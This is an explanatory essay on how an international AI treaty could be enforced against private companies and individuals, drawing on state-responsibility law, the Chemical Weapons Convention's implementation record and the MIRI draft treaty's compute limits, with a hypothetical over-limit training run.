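# Enforcing International AI Agreements Against Companies and Individuals

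## Why does a treaty not bind an AI company by itself?

An international AI agreement is a treaty between states that would limit the AI systems anyone may build or the hardware anyone may use to build them. No treaty in force caps AI development. Researchers have drafted several that would, and all of them face the same difficulty. Treaties create duties for governments, but private companies own most of the advanced chips, operate most of the data centres and employ most of the people who train the models. To enforce such a treaty, governments would have to make these companies comply.

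Suppose forty states conclude a treaty that forbids any training run (the computation that sets an AI model's internal numbers) above 10²⁴ operations. One of them, Arvenia, ratifies it. A year later, a private company in Arvenia starts a run ten times that size. The treaty alone usually doesn't bind the company, which never joined it. If Arvenia's parliament has passed no law about training runs, the run is legal there, so a prosecutor can't charge the company and a judge can't order it to stop. But Arvenia promised the other thirty-nine governments that it would not allow such runs, and they can hold it to that promise.

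Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the limit in this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for which, they concede, the political will does not yet exist. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second and is commonly compared with that of Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Under US export rules, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is that speed, in trillions of FLOP per second, multiplied by the 16 bits, which gives one H100 a TPP of about 15,800.

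A single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, would need two years. If the Arvenian company has 10,000 and runs them at half speed, the rate used in the draft's cost estimates, it would finish its run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks. Arvenia's government would have that long to notice the run and, if it has the power, stop it.

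### Parties, non-parties and national courts

A party to a treaty is a state that has accepted its duties, usually by signing and then ratifying it. A state may sign long before it ratifies. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which sets no limit on AI training, had 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force. UN talks on autonomous weapons also produced no firm commitment, only an agreement to keep talking, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

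A treaty binds only its parties. If Arvenia had not joined, the other parties would have had no claim against it under the treaty, and a company planning a large training run would have had a reason to move there.

Whether a treaty changes a country's domestic law depends on that country's constitution. British courts do not apply a treaty until Parliament has passed a statute giving it effect. Dutch courts can directly apply treaty provisions if their wording can bind everyone. The US Constitution ranks treaties as supreme law, but without a statute, American courts enforce only those they regard as "self-executing".

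*Medellín v. Texas*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2008, shows that a country can have an international obligation that its own courts will not enforce. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, had ruled that the United States must review the cases of Mexican prisoners whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Supreme Court held that such rulings were not binding federal law and that the president could not enforce them on his own. The United States still owed Mexico the review, but Medellín could not get a Texas court to carry it out, and Texas executed him in August 2008.

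Direct application would probably not help much with the Arvenian company anyway. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues provides that each party "prohibits and prevents" the forbidden development within its borders. Even a Dutch judge would read that as a duty on the Netherlands, not on a company. A criminal penalty would be even less likely, since courts in most countries will not convict anyone unless a law defined the offence beforehand. Treaties of this kind therefore depend on implementing legislation, the national law that turns a state's duty into rules and penalties for people and companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly requires such legislation.

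International criminal law is an exception, because it holds individuals directly responsible for war crimes and genocide. But the International Criminal Court can't try companies, and no crime in its statute concerns building AI.

### When the company's act is the state's own

So far we have treated the company as a purely private actor. Other governments might dispute that, because if the run is Arvenia's own act, Arvenia has broken the treaty outright, however hard it tried to police its companies.

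The usual reference on state responsibility is a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts draw on them heavily. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes. The conduct of private persons is not attributable to a state by default.

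Article 4 attributes to the state whatever its organs do, at any level of government, so a training run in a defence ministry's laboratory is the state's act. Article 5 extends this to other bodies that the law has given some governmental authority, but only while they are using it. If Arvenia's law empowers a private firm to certify data centres and the firm certifies one that it knows is in breach, the certification is Arvenia's act, even if the firm ignored Arvenia's instructions. If the same firm trains an oversized model for its own profit, article 5 does not apply.

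Most of the argument about AI companies would fall under article 8, which attributes conduct to a state when a person or group acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have long disagreed about how much control this requires. When Nicaragua sued the United States over its backing of the contra rebels, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but declined to treat everything the contras did as American conduct because general dependence and support were not enough. An appeals chamber of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić. The International Law Commission was largely unpersuaded, because the tribunal was judging individuals and deciding which laws of war applied, not ruling on the responsibility of a state.

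Under the standard set in the Nicaragua case, subsidies, cheap electricity and a large defence contract would not make the company's training run attributable to Arvenia. An order to train that particular model probably would. It is hard to predict how a court would rule if the government saw the training plan in advance, liked it and said nothing.

Under Article 11, private conduct counts as an act of the state if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The usual example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran, but it treated the occupation as an act of the state once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A president probably does not adopt the company's training run by congratulating the company, but may do so by taking over the model as a national project.

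### The duty to prevent

Iran was also responsible for the first phase of the embassy seizure because, although the militants were not its agents then, it had done nothing to protect the building. Lawyers call this kind of obligation a due diligence duty, which means that a state must make reasonable efforts to stop private actors under its jurisdiction from causing a prohibited result.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice considered how much effort a state can reasonably be expected to make. Uruguay had authorised two companies to build pulp mills on a river that it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty obliged both countries to prevent pollution of the river by prescribing appropriate rules and measures. Argentina argued that this was a duty of result, so Uruguay would breach it if harmful pollution occurred, whatever Uruguay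 had done to prevent it. The Court agreed with Uruguay that it was a duty of conduct, which required due diligence. A state exercising due diligence must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with a certain vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring them. The Court found that Uruguay had not breached this duty, but had breached its procedural obligations by authorising the mills before notifying Argentina through the joint river commission.

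Arvenia would easily fail this test because it had no law on training runs a year after ratifying. It would also fail if it had a statute that nobody enforced. But if it had licensed and inspected its data centres, and the company had deceived the inspectors, Arvenia might have met all its obligations even though the forbidden model was built. That outcome is more tolerable under an environmental treaty than under an AI agreement whose drafters fear a single irreversible violation.

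This is presumably why Scher and colleagues wrote "prevents" and not "endeavours to prevent". It is debatable whether the verb would create a stricter duty, since the river treaty used it too, though that treaty also named the means. Timing is another problem, because under article 14 of the International Law Commission's text, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The other thirty-nine governments therefore could not claim a breach just because Arvenia delayed passing its statute, unless the treaty also contained a separate duty to legislate by a fixed date.

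In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court found that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The summary in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) also lists a breaching state's duties to stop the breach, guarantee that it will not repeat it, and make full reparation to injured states. The opinion is not binding and concerns emissions, but it strongly supports treating a missing statute as the state's own wrong. These remedies all apply between states, however, so the Arvenian company pays nothing and receives no order.

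### The private actors that an agreement must reach

The developer that starts the run is only one of the parties whose conduct matters. The others are those that handle the chips, from the factory onwards.

Very few firms operate at the start of that path, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory. Designers such as Nvidia choose the first buyers and decide what a chip can do, including whether it has any built-in way to verify how it is used. A handful of governments have jurisdiction over all these firms, which makes this the easiest stretch of the path to regulate.

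After a chip is first sold, control over its use is split among several groups. Server makers and resellers know, or could find out, who is buying a machine and where it is going. Procurement networks, which are traders and front companies that buy for someone who could not buy openly, falsify that information for profit. Cloud providers hold the machines and the billing records and can cut a customer off. Their customers decide what the machines compute, and may never own a chip or visit the country where it runs.

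Developers choose the size of a training run and hold the finished model, which is a file that people can copy. Researchers develop better methods, which reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a cap on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as chips.

Nobody has a complete list of who owns the world's frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and owners it could not identify. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

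### The five links of enforcement

Five conditions must all hold for the Arvenian company to stop the run or never start it. National law must forbid the run, and the ban must apply to companies and the people in charge of them. Arvenia must have jurisdiction over the actor, which is simple when the company, its staff and its chips are all in the capital, but much harder when a foreign customer rents the chips through a subsidiary elsewhere. Someone must detect the run in time, which here means within about three weeks. The penalty must matter to a company that may expect billions from the finished model, since it will otherwise budget for the fine. Finally, the government must be willing to act against a firm it may regard as a national asset.

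The run can go ahead if any one link is missing. Even a ruinous penalty deters little if nobody can detect the run, and inspectors who do detect it can achieve little if it is legal. The government's willingness affects all the other links, because the government proposes the statute, funds the inspectors and decides whether to prosecute. It also faces pressure not to regulate. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and thought this pressure might grow as the technology advanced.

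## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention reach companies and individuals?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the closest existing model for an AI agreement that has to bind private firms. It bans chemical weapons, but private companies make and trade most of the chemicals that go into them. Its 193 parties therefore also promised to pass laws binding everyone on their territory and to let foreign inspectors into private factories. The convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to carry out the inspections and keep track of the laws.

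### One plant, from the treaty to the factory gate

Suppose a company in Arvenia, the imaginary country from the oversized training run example, makes 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Ink and dye makers use thiodiglycol as a solvent, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning a chemical that can be used to make the gas.

Article I of the convention forbids Arvenia to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article VII extends the ban to the company by requiring each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) from doing on its territory anything that the convention forbids to a state. Each party must back this ban with criminal law and apply that law to its own nationals wherever they are, so that Arvenia can prosecute an Arvenian chemist who makes mustard gas abroad. It must also give other parties legal assistance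 and designate a national authority, the domestic agency that deals with the OPCW.

The Convention's rule on conduct abroad covers only natural persons, so a party need not legislate for what its companies do through a foreign branch. The duty of legal assistance requires only help in "the appropriate form", and no clause obliges a party to extradite a suspect.

Whether the plant's product is legal depends on what it is for. Article II treats any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The same 20 tonnes that ink makers could use as a solvent would be a chemical weapon if they were meant for mustard gas. This definition covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but its weakness is that inspectors can't see what a chemical is meant for.

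Article VI of the convention requires each party to ensure that people use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and to open certain chemicals and plants to verification. The most important chemicals are listed in three schedules. India's national authority (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the negotiators chose them by toxicity, past use in warfare and commercial usefulness. The convention's annexes set thresholds for each schedule and add a fourth group for large plants that make other organic chemicals.

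| Group | Example | Declaration required | Routine inspection | Export to a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | All production, except in laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine | All declared facilities | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne a year (less for the most toxic) | Above 10 tonnes (less for the most toxic) | Banned since 2000 |
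| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes | Only with an end-use certificate |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Above 200 tonnes a year (30 for some types) | Above 200 tonnes | No limit |

The Arvenian plant's 20 tonnes is above both Schedule 2 thresholds. Each year the company reports to the national authority how much of the chemical it made, processed or used. The authority checks the figures and sends a declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. If the OPCW picks the plant for inspection, it gives Arvenia at least 48 hours' notice. The inspectors compare the plant's records and equipment with the declaration, and look for missing product and traces of Schedule 1 chemicals. They must avoid intruding unduly on lawful business and must protect the company's secrets under a separate annex on confidentiality.

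The company may sell its thiodiglycol to customers in other countries that have joined the convention, subject to Arvenia's export rules, but not to customers in countries that haven't joined. To sell a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene to a customer in a non-member country, it would first need a certificate from that country's government stating what the buyer will use the chemical for. These limits gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

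Routine inspections are sparse and cover only declared sites. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government supported "restoring 241 industry inspections", a small number compared with the several thousand plants open to inspection. For undeclared sites, any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, but none did so in the convention's first quarter-century.

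### What the national statutes add

OPCW inspectors cannot force a private factory to let them in. National law has to provide that power, along with the penalties for lying on a form.

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It applies to acts abroad by British nationals and, going beyond the convention's requirements, by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. A firm needs a licence to produce or use Schedule 1 chemicals. Officials can demand records from companies, and inspectors have a legal right of entry.

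The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 has a similar ban, and its definition of a "person" includes corporations. Inspections raised a constitutional problem because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Congress therefore required officials to seek a warrant if the owner refuses consent. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

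India's statute of 2000 reaches further abroad than either. It covers Indian citizens overseas and the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies, according to the text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. It also requires people who handle the relevant chemicals to register with the government. The convention allows this because it sets only a minimum, so a company's exposure depends heavily on where it incorporated.

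### How many parties have passed the laws

In October 2003, more than six years after the convention entered into force, only about a third of its parties had legislation covering all the key areas, and about 60 per cent had told the OPCW what measures they had taken, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The parties responded that month by adopting an action plan, which asked every party to send in the full text of its laws and set November 2005 as the deadline for enacting them.

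In 2013 the parties replaced the old criteria, which they considered obsolete, with a list of "initial measures". The list is the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare, and it covers definitions, controls on scheduled chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority. Because the criteria changed, the 2003 figure is not strictly comparable with the later ones.

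| Date | Parties with some legislation | Covering all initial measures | Covering only some | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 | 35 | 47 |
| 2019 | 160 | 119 | 41 | 33 |
| July 2020 | 158 | 119 | 39 | 35 |
| July 2024 | 164 | 128 | 36 | 29 |
| July 2025 | 166 | 130 | 36 | 27 |
| March 2026 | 167 | 131 | 36 | 26 |

The newest row comes from an OPCW note on counter-terrorism (2026). Between 2013 and March 2026, 24 more parties reached full coverage, or about two a year. At that pace, the last of the remaining 62 would pass its law in the late 2050s.

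The figures also rest on governments' own reports. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2020) attributes changes such as the 2020 dip to corrections made after officials reviewed the legal texts, so the dip did not mean that countries had repealed their laws. When a government does not answer the annual questionnaire, the OPCW generally leaves its earlier status in place. Only nine of the 27 parties with no reported law in 2025 replied. The table also can't show whether a complete statute is enforced.

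OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) breaks the July 2025 total down by duty:

| Duty | Parties reporting full implementation |
|---|---|
| National authority designated | 192 |
| Ban on chemical weapons in national law | 153 |
| Criminal penalties for breaking the ban | 150 |
| Criminal law extended to nationals abroad | 132 (9 more in part) |
| Inspectors' access to facilities | 118 (12 more in part) |

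Almost every government has named an office, which takes little parliamentary time. Far fewer have extended their criminal law to what their nationals do abroad, as Article VII requires. In the 61 that have not fully done so, including nine with partial provisions, a national who worked on a chemical weapon in another country might face no charge on coming home. The access figure is less alarming than it seems, because some of the parties not counted in it have no plants to inspect.

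Coverage varies by region. All 23 Eastern European parties cover the initial measures, as do 26 of the 29 in the Western group, but only 25 of the 52 in Africa do. The reasons the OPCW gives for the gaps are practical and don't include hostility to the treaty. They are other priorities, elections that replace the ministers who understood the bill, disagreement between ministries, staff turnover, and a shortage of lawyers able to draft legislation.

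Countries are even slower to update their laws. In 2019 the parties agreed to add new nerve agents to Schedule 1, after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. The change bound all parties from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 of them that the change had taken effect in national law.

### What the action plan and drafting help changed

Many parties missed the 2005 deadline, and 82 still lacked full coverage in 2013. The plan's more lasting effect was to turn a vague duty into one that was measured every year, with a list of the countries that were behind. Replies to the questionnaire rose from 53 in 2014 to 136 in 2025, so some of the apparent progress since 2013 may come from better reporting of older laws.

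The OPCW also helps governments write the laws. Its *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers sample clauses, with a warning that they are illustrations and not a model law. OPCW lawyers comment on draft bills, and the organisation invites politicians to The Hague. Three members of the Marshall Islands parliament visited in July 2025, and the country adopted its law that September. It's hard to know how much the visit contributed, because the programme picks countries that are already close to legislating. The law matters more than the country's size suggests, because the Marshall Islands runs one of the world's largest ship registries.

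Outside lawyers can draft a law for a country, but they can't make its parliament vote on it. Of the 27 parties that had no law implementing the Convention in July 2025, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft. Some drafts had sat untouched for years, and the Gambia, the Niger and Somalia had abandoned theirs and planned to start again.

### Aum Shinrikyo, the Belgian exporters and Carol Anne Bond

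The need for criminal law was clear before the convention entered into force. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, built its own sarin plant near Mount Fuji in the early 1990s and bought chemicals and equipment through front companies. Its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed more than twenty people and injured thousands.

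When the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, Japan had signed the convention but not ratified it, and no Japanese law specifically banned making or possessing sarin. Police had found sarin residues near the sect's compound months earlier. They held back partly because they had no such offence to act on and partly because they were wary of raiding a religious organisation. They could bring murder charges only after people had died. Within about a month of the attack, Japan's parliament passed one law implementing the convention and another aimed at sarin and similar substances. Japan ratified the convention that September. Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, cited the attack as proof that the treaty banning biological weapons also needed penal legislation.

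It is less clear that the convention's inspections would have found the plant, since Aum would not have declared it. A sect that bought Schedule 3 chemicals would not have appeared in the declarations either, because the OPCW checklist for legislators requires declarations from sites that produce such chemicals, not from those that only consume them. A suspicious supplier would have had a better chance of detecting the plant. The OPCW has since been writing "know your customer" guidelines for chemical sellers, aimed mainly at smaller firms and poorer countries.

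The Belgian case concerned ordinary traders. Between 2014 and 2016, three Flemish companies sent 168 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria and Lebanon. Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant, but also an ingredient of sarin. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp fined the companies and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The companies argued that they had not known they needed a licence. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had turned the shipments into a weapon.

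A European Union rule on exports to Syria, adopted during the civil war, made this conviction possible. The convention's trade limits didn't apply, because isopropanol is in none of the schedules and Syria had stopped being a non-party when it joined in 2013. The convention's general duty to keep toxic chemicals to peaceful uses did cover the shipments, but customs officers can only enforce a rule that names the product, the purity and the destination. Syria still had no law implementing the convention in July 2025.

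Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist in Pennsylvania whose husband had fathered a child with her friend. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least two dozen times. The friend usually noticed the chemicals, but suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 Act, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The Act closely follows the convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon. Read literally, it covered Bond, because her chemicals were toxic and her purpose was not peaceful. Verrilli, Carlin and colleagues defended the conviction before the Supreme Court in *Brief for the United States*, quoting the Act's ban on knowingly acquiring, possessing or using such a weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices ruled for Bond. Six of them held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local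 assault, which the states normally prosecute, into a federal chemical weapons offence. The other three thought the Act did cover her, but that the Constitution did not allow it to.

The ruling did little harm to the convention, because prosecutors can still use the Act against terrorists and serious poisoners. But it shows the risk of copying a treaty's definitions into a domestic statute. Diplomats write broad definitions so that no state can evade them, and a judge who has to apply the same words to a private person may narrow them. The majority also declined to decide how far Congress may use a treaty to legislate on matters that would otherwise belong to the states. A court is unlikely to treat an oversized training run as a local matter, but a statute that states its reach explicitly would give a defendant less to argue about.

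### A duty for states that never joined

In April 2004 the UN Security Council imposed part of this system on every country. Its members were alarmed to learn that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology through a private network. Resolution 1540, which they adopted unanimously, requires all states to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds even countries that have never joined the convention, such as Egypt and North Korea.

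It also asked every state to report on its measures within six months. About 130 had done so after two years, and about 185 of the 193 UN members had by 2022. That is a high reporting rate, but a first report may describe a thorough statute or admit that none exists. The committee that receives the reports mostly keeps a chart of each country's laws and matches governments with offers of help. Some of these offers come from the OPCW, which joins workshops on legislation and border control. The committee has no inspectors and imposes no penalties.

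The OPCW's count gives a rough measure of the resolution's effect. In July 2025, 21 years after it passed, 43 parties to the convention had still not reported full criminal penalties for breaking its central ban. Nearly all of them were legally bound to enact such penalties by both the convention and the Council. The Council's requirement may have sped some countries up, but it plainly was not enough.

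A similar Security Council resolution on AI could require states outside a treaty to ban forbidden training runs, which no treaty can do. But any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it, so it could not be imposed on the United States or China. Several governments complained in 2004 that the Council was making general law for states that had not negotiated it. That objection would probably be stronger for a technology that many countries see as the basis of their future growth.

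### What would carry over to AI

The convention's chain of reporting would be the easiest part to apply to AI. Like the thiodiglycol plant, a data centre operator could report to a national authority, which would check its chip figures and pass them to an international body. Thresholds would exempt small operators, as the 16-chip limit does in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Chemical firms have accepted international inspections since the 1990s, under negotiated rules on what the inspectors may see and repeat, which is evidence against the objection that no company would let foreign inspectors near its secrets. An AI developer might fear a leak more than a chemical firm does, because a thief can use a copied model at once. Article VII's wording on natural and legal persons is a sensible starting point for an AI statute.

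The convention's schedules of chemicals are much harder to copy for AI. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so a government can ban it with a few narrow exceptions, and an inspector can identify it from a sample. But the same AI chip can forecast the weather or train a forbidden model with no visible change to its hardware. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips had computed, from logs or from a device that records their use. The legal test could be simpler than the convention's, however. A cap on the size of a training run applies whatever the developer intends, so a prosecutor would not need to prove a purpose.

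Borders also give states less control over AI than over chemicals. The Arvenian company has to make its thiodiglycol somewhere and deliver it to a buyer abroad, which gives customs officers a chance to stop the drums. A developer can rent chips in another country and send only data across the border. A criminal law that applied abroad only to natural persons, which is all Article VII requires, would not cover a company that trained its model through a foreign subsidiary. The British and Indian statutes come closer to what an AI agreement would need, though the British one may not cover a British parent's separate foreign subsidiary.

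The chemical industry was also easier to regulate than the AI industry would be. By the 1990s chemical weapons were worth almost nothing to chemical companies, and the main American trade association lobbied for ratification, partly because its members stood to lose sales if the United States did not join. An AI agreement would restrict the product that the leading developers most want to build, so they would have reason to oppose the statute, contest the inspections and look for a country with neither.

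A country with no law implementing an AI agreement would also be more dangerous than one with no law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tuvalu has no law implementing the Convention, and this has probably harmed nobody, because a poison gas programme there would have to bring in chemists and almost everything else from abroad. An AI developer would need chips, electricity and a good network connection in the country, but its staff could work from elsewhere. About two more countries a year adopt complete laws implementing the Convention. That pace has been tolerable for chemical weapons, but under an AI agreement it would leave developers many countries to choose from.

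## What would a national law implementing an AI agreement have to contain?

A country that joined an AI agreement would need a statute that its licensing officers, prosecutors and judges could apply to a company. No country has one, because there is no agreement to implement. The most detailed guide to what it would contain is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *Summary* says the institute published the draft in November 2025 because it believes superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. A related text from If Anyone Builds It, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warns that its writers are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, so legislators would have to work out much of the statute themselves.

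### What the draft would demand of private actors

The draft lets anyone carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP without approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. This limit exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and the developers of many had published them. Governments can't recall the published models, but they can stop anyone from using a large cluster to improve them.

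Before a training run could be approved, the government would have to send all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP to a new international technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Academics would need approval too, because sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab.

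The rules on chips apply however the owner uses them. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a facility that the government has declared. Governments have 120 days to register these clusters, including serial numbers where they exist, and must update the register every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's consent. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. Sales between parties are allowed by default, but the technical body tracks them. Large data centres stay in place and in private hands, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely.

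The restrictions on research are the most contentious part. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over scattered machines, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each line of work as "controlled", meaning that officials monitor it, or "banned". Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Under Article IX, each party needs a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations of the ban heavily enough to deter them. The agency must also give anyone who accidentally finds a forbidden result a secure place to report it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this kind of contact feasible, though about 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

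Article X protects whistleblowers, including contractors and suppliers, as well as whistleblowers' relatives. Governments must stop employers from retaliating, treat confidentiality agreements as void where they would block a report, and offer asylum. The draft does not guarantee rewards, because some governments might see them as paying citizens to defect.

### A treaty that leaves the choice to each party

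The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI takes almost the opposite approach. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose, and can choose to do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The convention prescribes no penalties. It also exempts research and development on unreleased systems, unless testing could affect people's rights, so it would hardly apply to a training run.

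Parties' declarations show how wide a choice they have in how to cover companies. In Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, the European Union states that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, while Ukraine promises other appropriate measures without naming any.

By mid-October the convention had only one of the five ratifications it needs, the EU's of 15 May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, at least three of the five must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so the convention will bind nobody until four more signatories ratify it, including at least three members.

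Britain's current proposal looks more like this convention than like the MIRI draft. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include a cap on training. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. That order risks a gap like the one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when many parties went years without an implementing statute. A government could avoid this by drafting its bill during the talks.

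### One training run under a complete statute

Suppose Arvenia has joined an agreement like the MIRI draft and passed a full statute. A company there, Quillon, owns 2,000 H100s in a declared data centre. It obtains a licence for a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes just under six days at half the chips' peak speed. On the sixth day the model is still improving, and the technical director tells an engineer to let the run continue. The run passes 10²⁴ FLOP on the twelfth day. The company stops it on the twentieth day, after using 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

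The statute first has to define the offence. If it bans only runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, Quillon commits no crime until the twelfth day. A separate offence of exceeding a licence would let the authorities act on the sixth day. The statute also needs rules for counting computation. The draft has a good rule that prevents developers from lowering their total by computing with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. But the draft's limits apply to each run, so Quillon might argue that ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² FLOP were each within the limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, but a criminal court would need a clearer rule. California's law on frontier models already has one, which adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to the total for the original run.

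The law must also specify the mental element, meaning what the accused must have known or intended. Quillon's director knew the licensed limit and ordered the engineer to ignore it, and the engineer may have known it too. If an outside firm operates the data centre, it may have seen only the electricity meter. A sensible statute would reserve prison for people who knew the run was illegal or deliberately avoided finding out, and would fine a company that was merely careless. It should not copy the draft's rule that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That presumption avoids arguments about motives between governments, but in a criminal trial it would conflict with the presumption of innocence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that could have had this effect.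 The simplest solution is to leave the aim out of the offence.

The licence would depend on the two foreign inspectors, and the draft sets no deadline for them. The statute could at least require Arvenia's own authority to decide on its part of the application within a fixed time. The statute would also have to define what the licence covers. The draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance, which matters because engineers routinely adjust runs in progress.

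Proving the case against Quillon would depend on its records. Under one of the draft's checks, operators declare what their chips did, and some of the declared work is run again to see whether the results match. That is possible only if the company has kept the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model. The statute should therefore require it to keep them for some years and make falsifying a log a separate offence. Otherwise, a company facing a heavy penalty for the run would be better off destroying the files.

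Inspectors need the right to enter sites, copy logs and order a pause. An inspector who compared Quillon's log with its licence on the seventh day would still have had more than four days to stop the run before it reached the banned size. A court hearing could easily take longer, so the authority must be able to order a pause itself, with a judge reviewing the order afterwards. For challenge inspections, the draft gives a government only 24 hours to open a suspected site, so a country that requires warrants would need a judge on call.

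The law has to deal with the forbidden model as well as punish the offenders. If the court only fines Quillon and imprisons the director, the company still has the model file. The statute should let the court order Quillon to surrender or destroy every copy, and let the authority freeze the file until the trial.

The director could also have finished the run on rented chips in a neighbouring country, so the statute should cover runs that Arvenian companies and nationals carry out abroad or direct from home.

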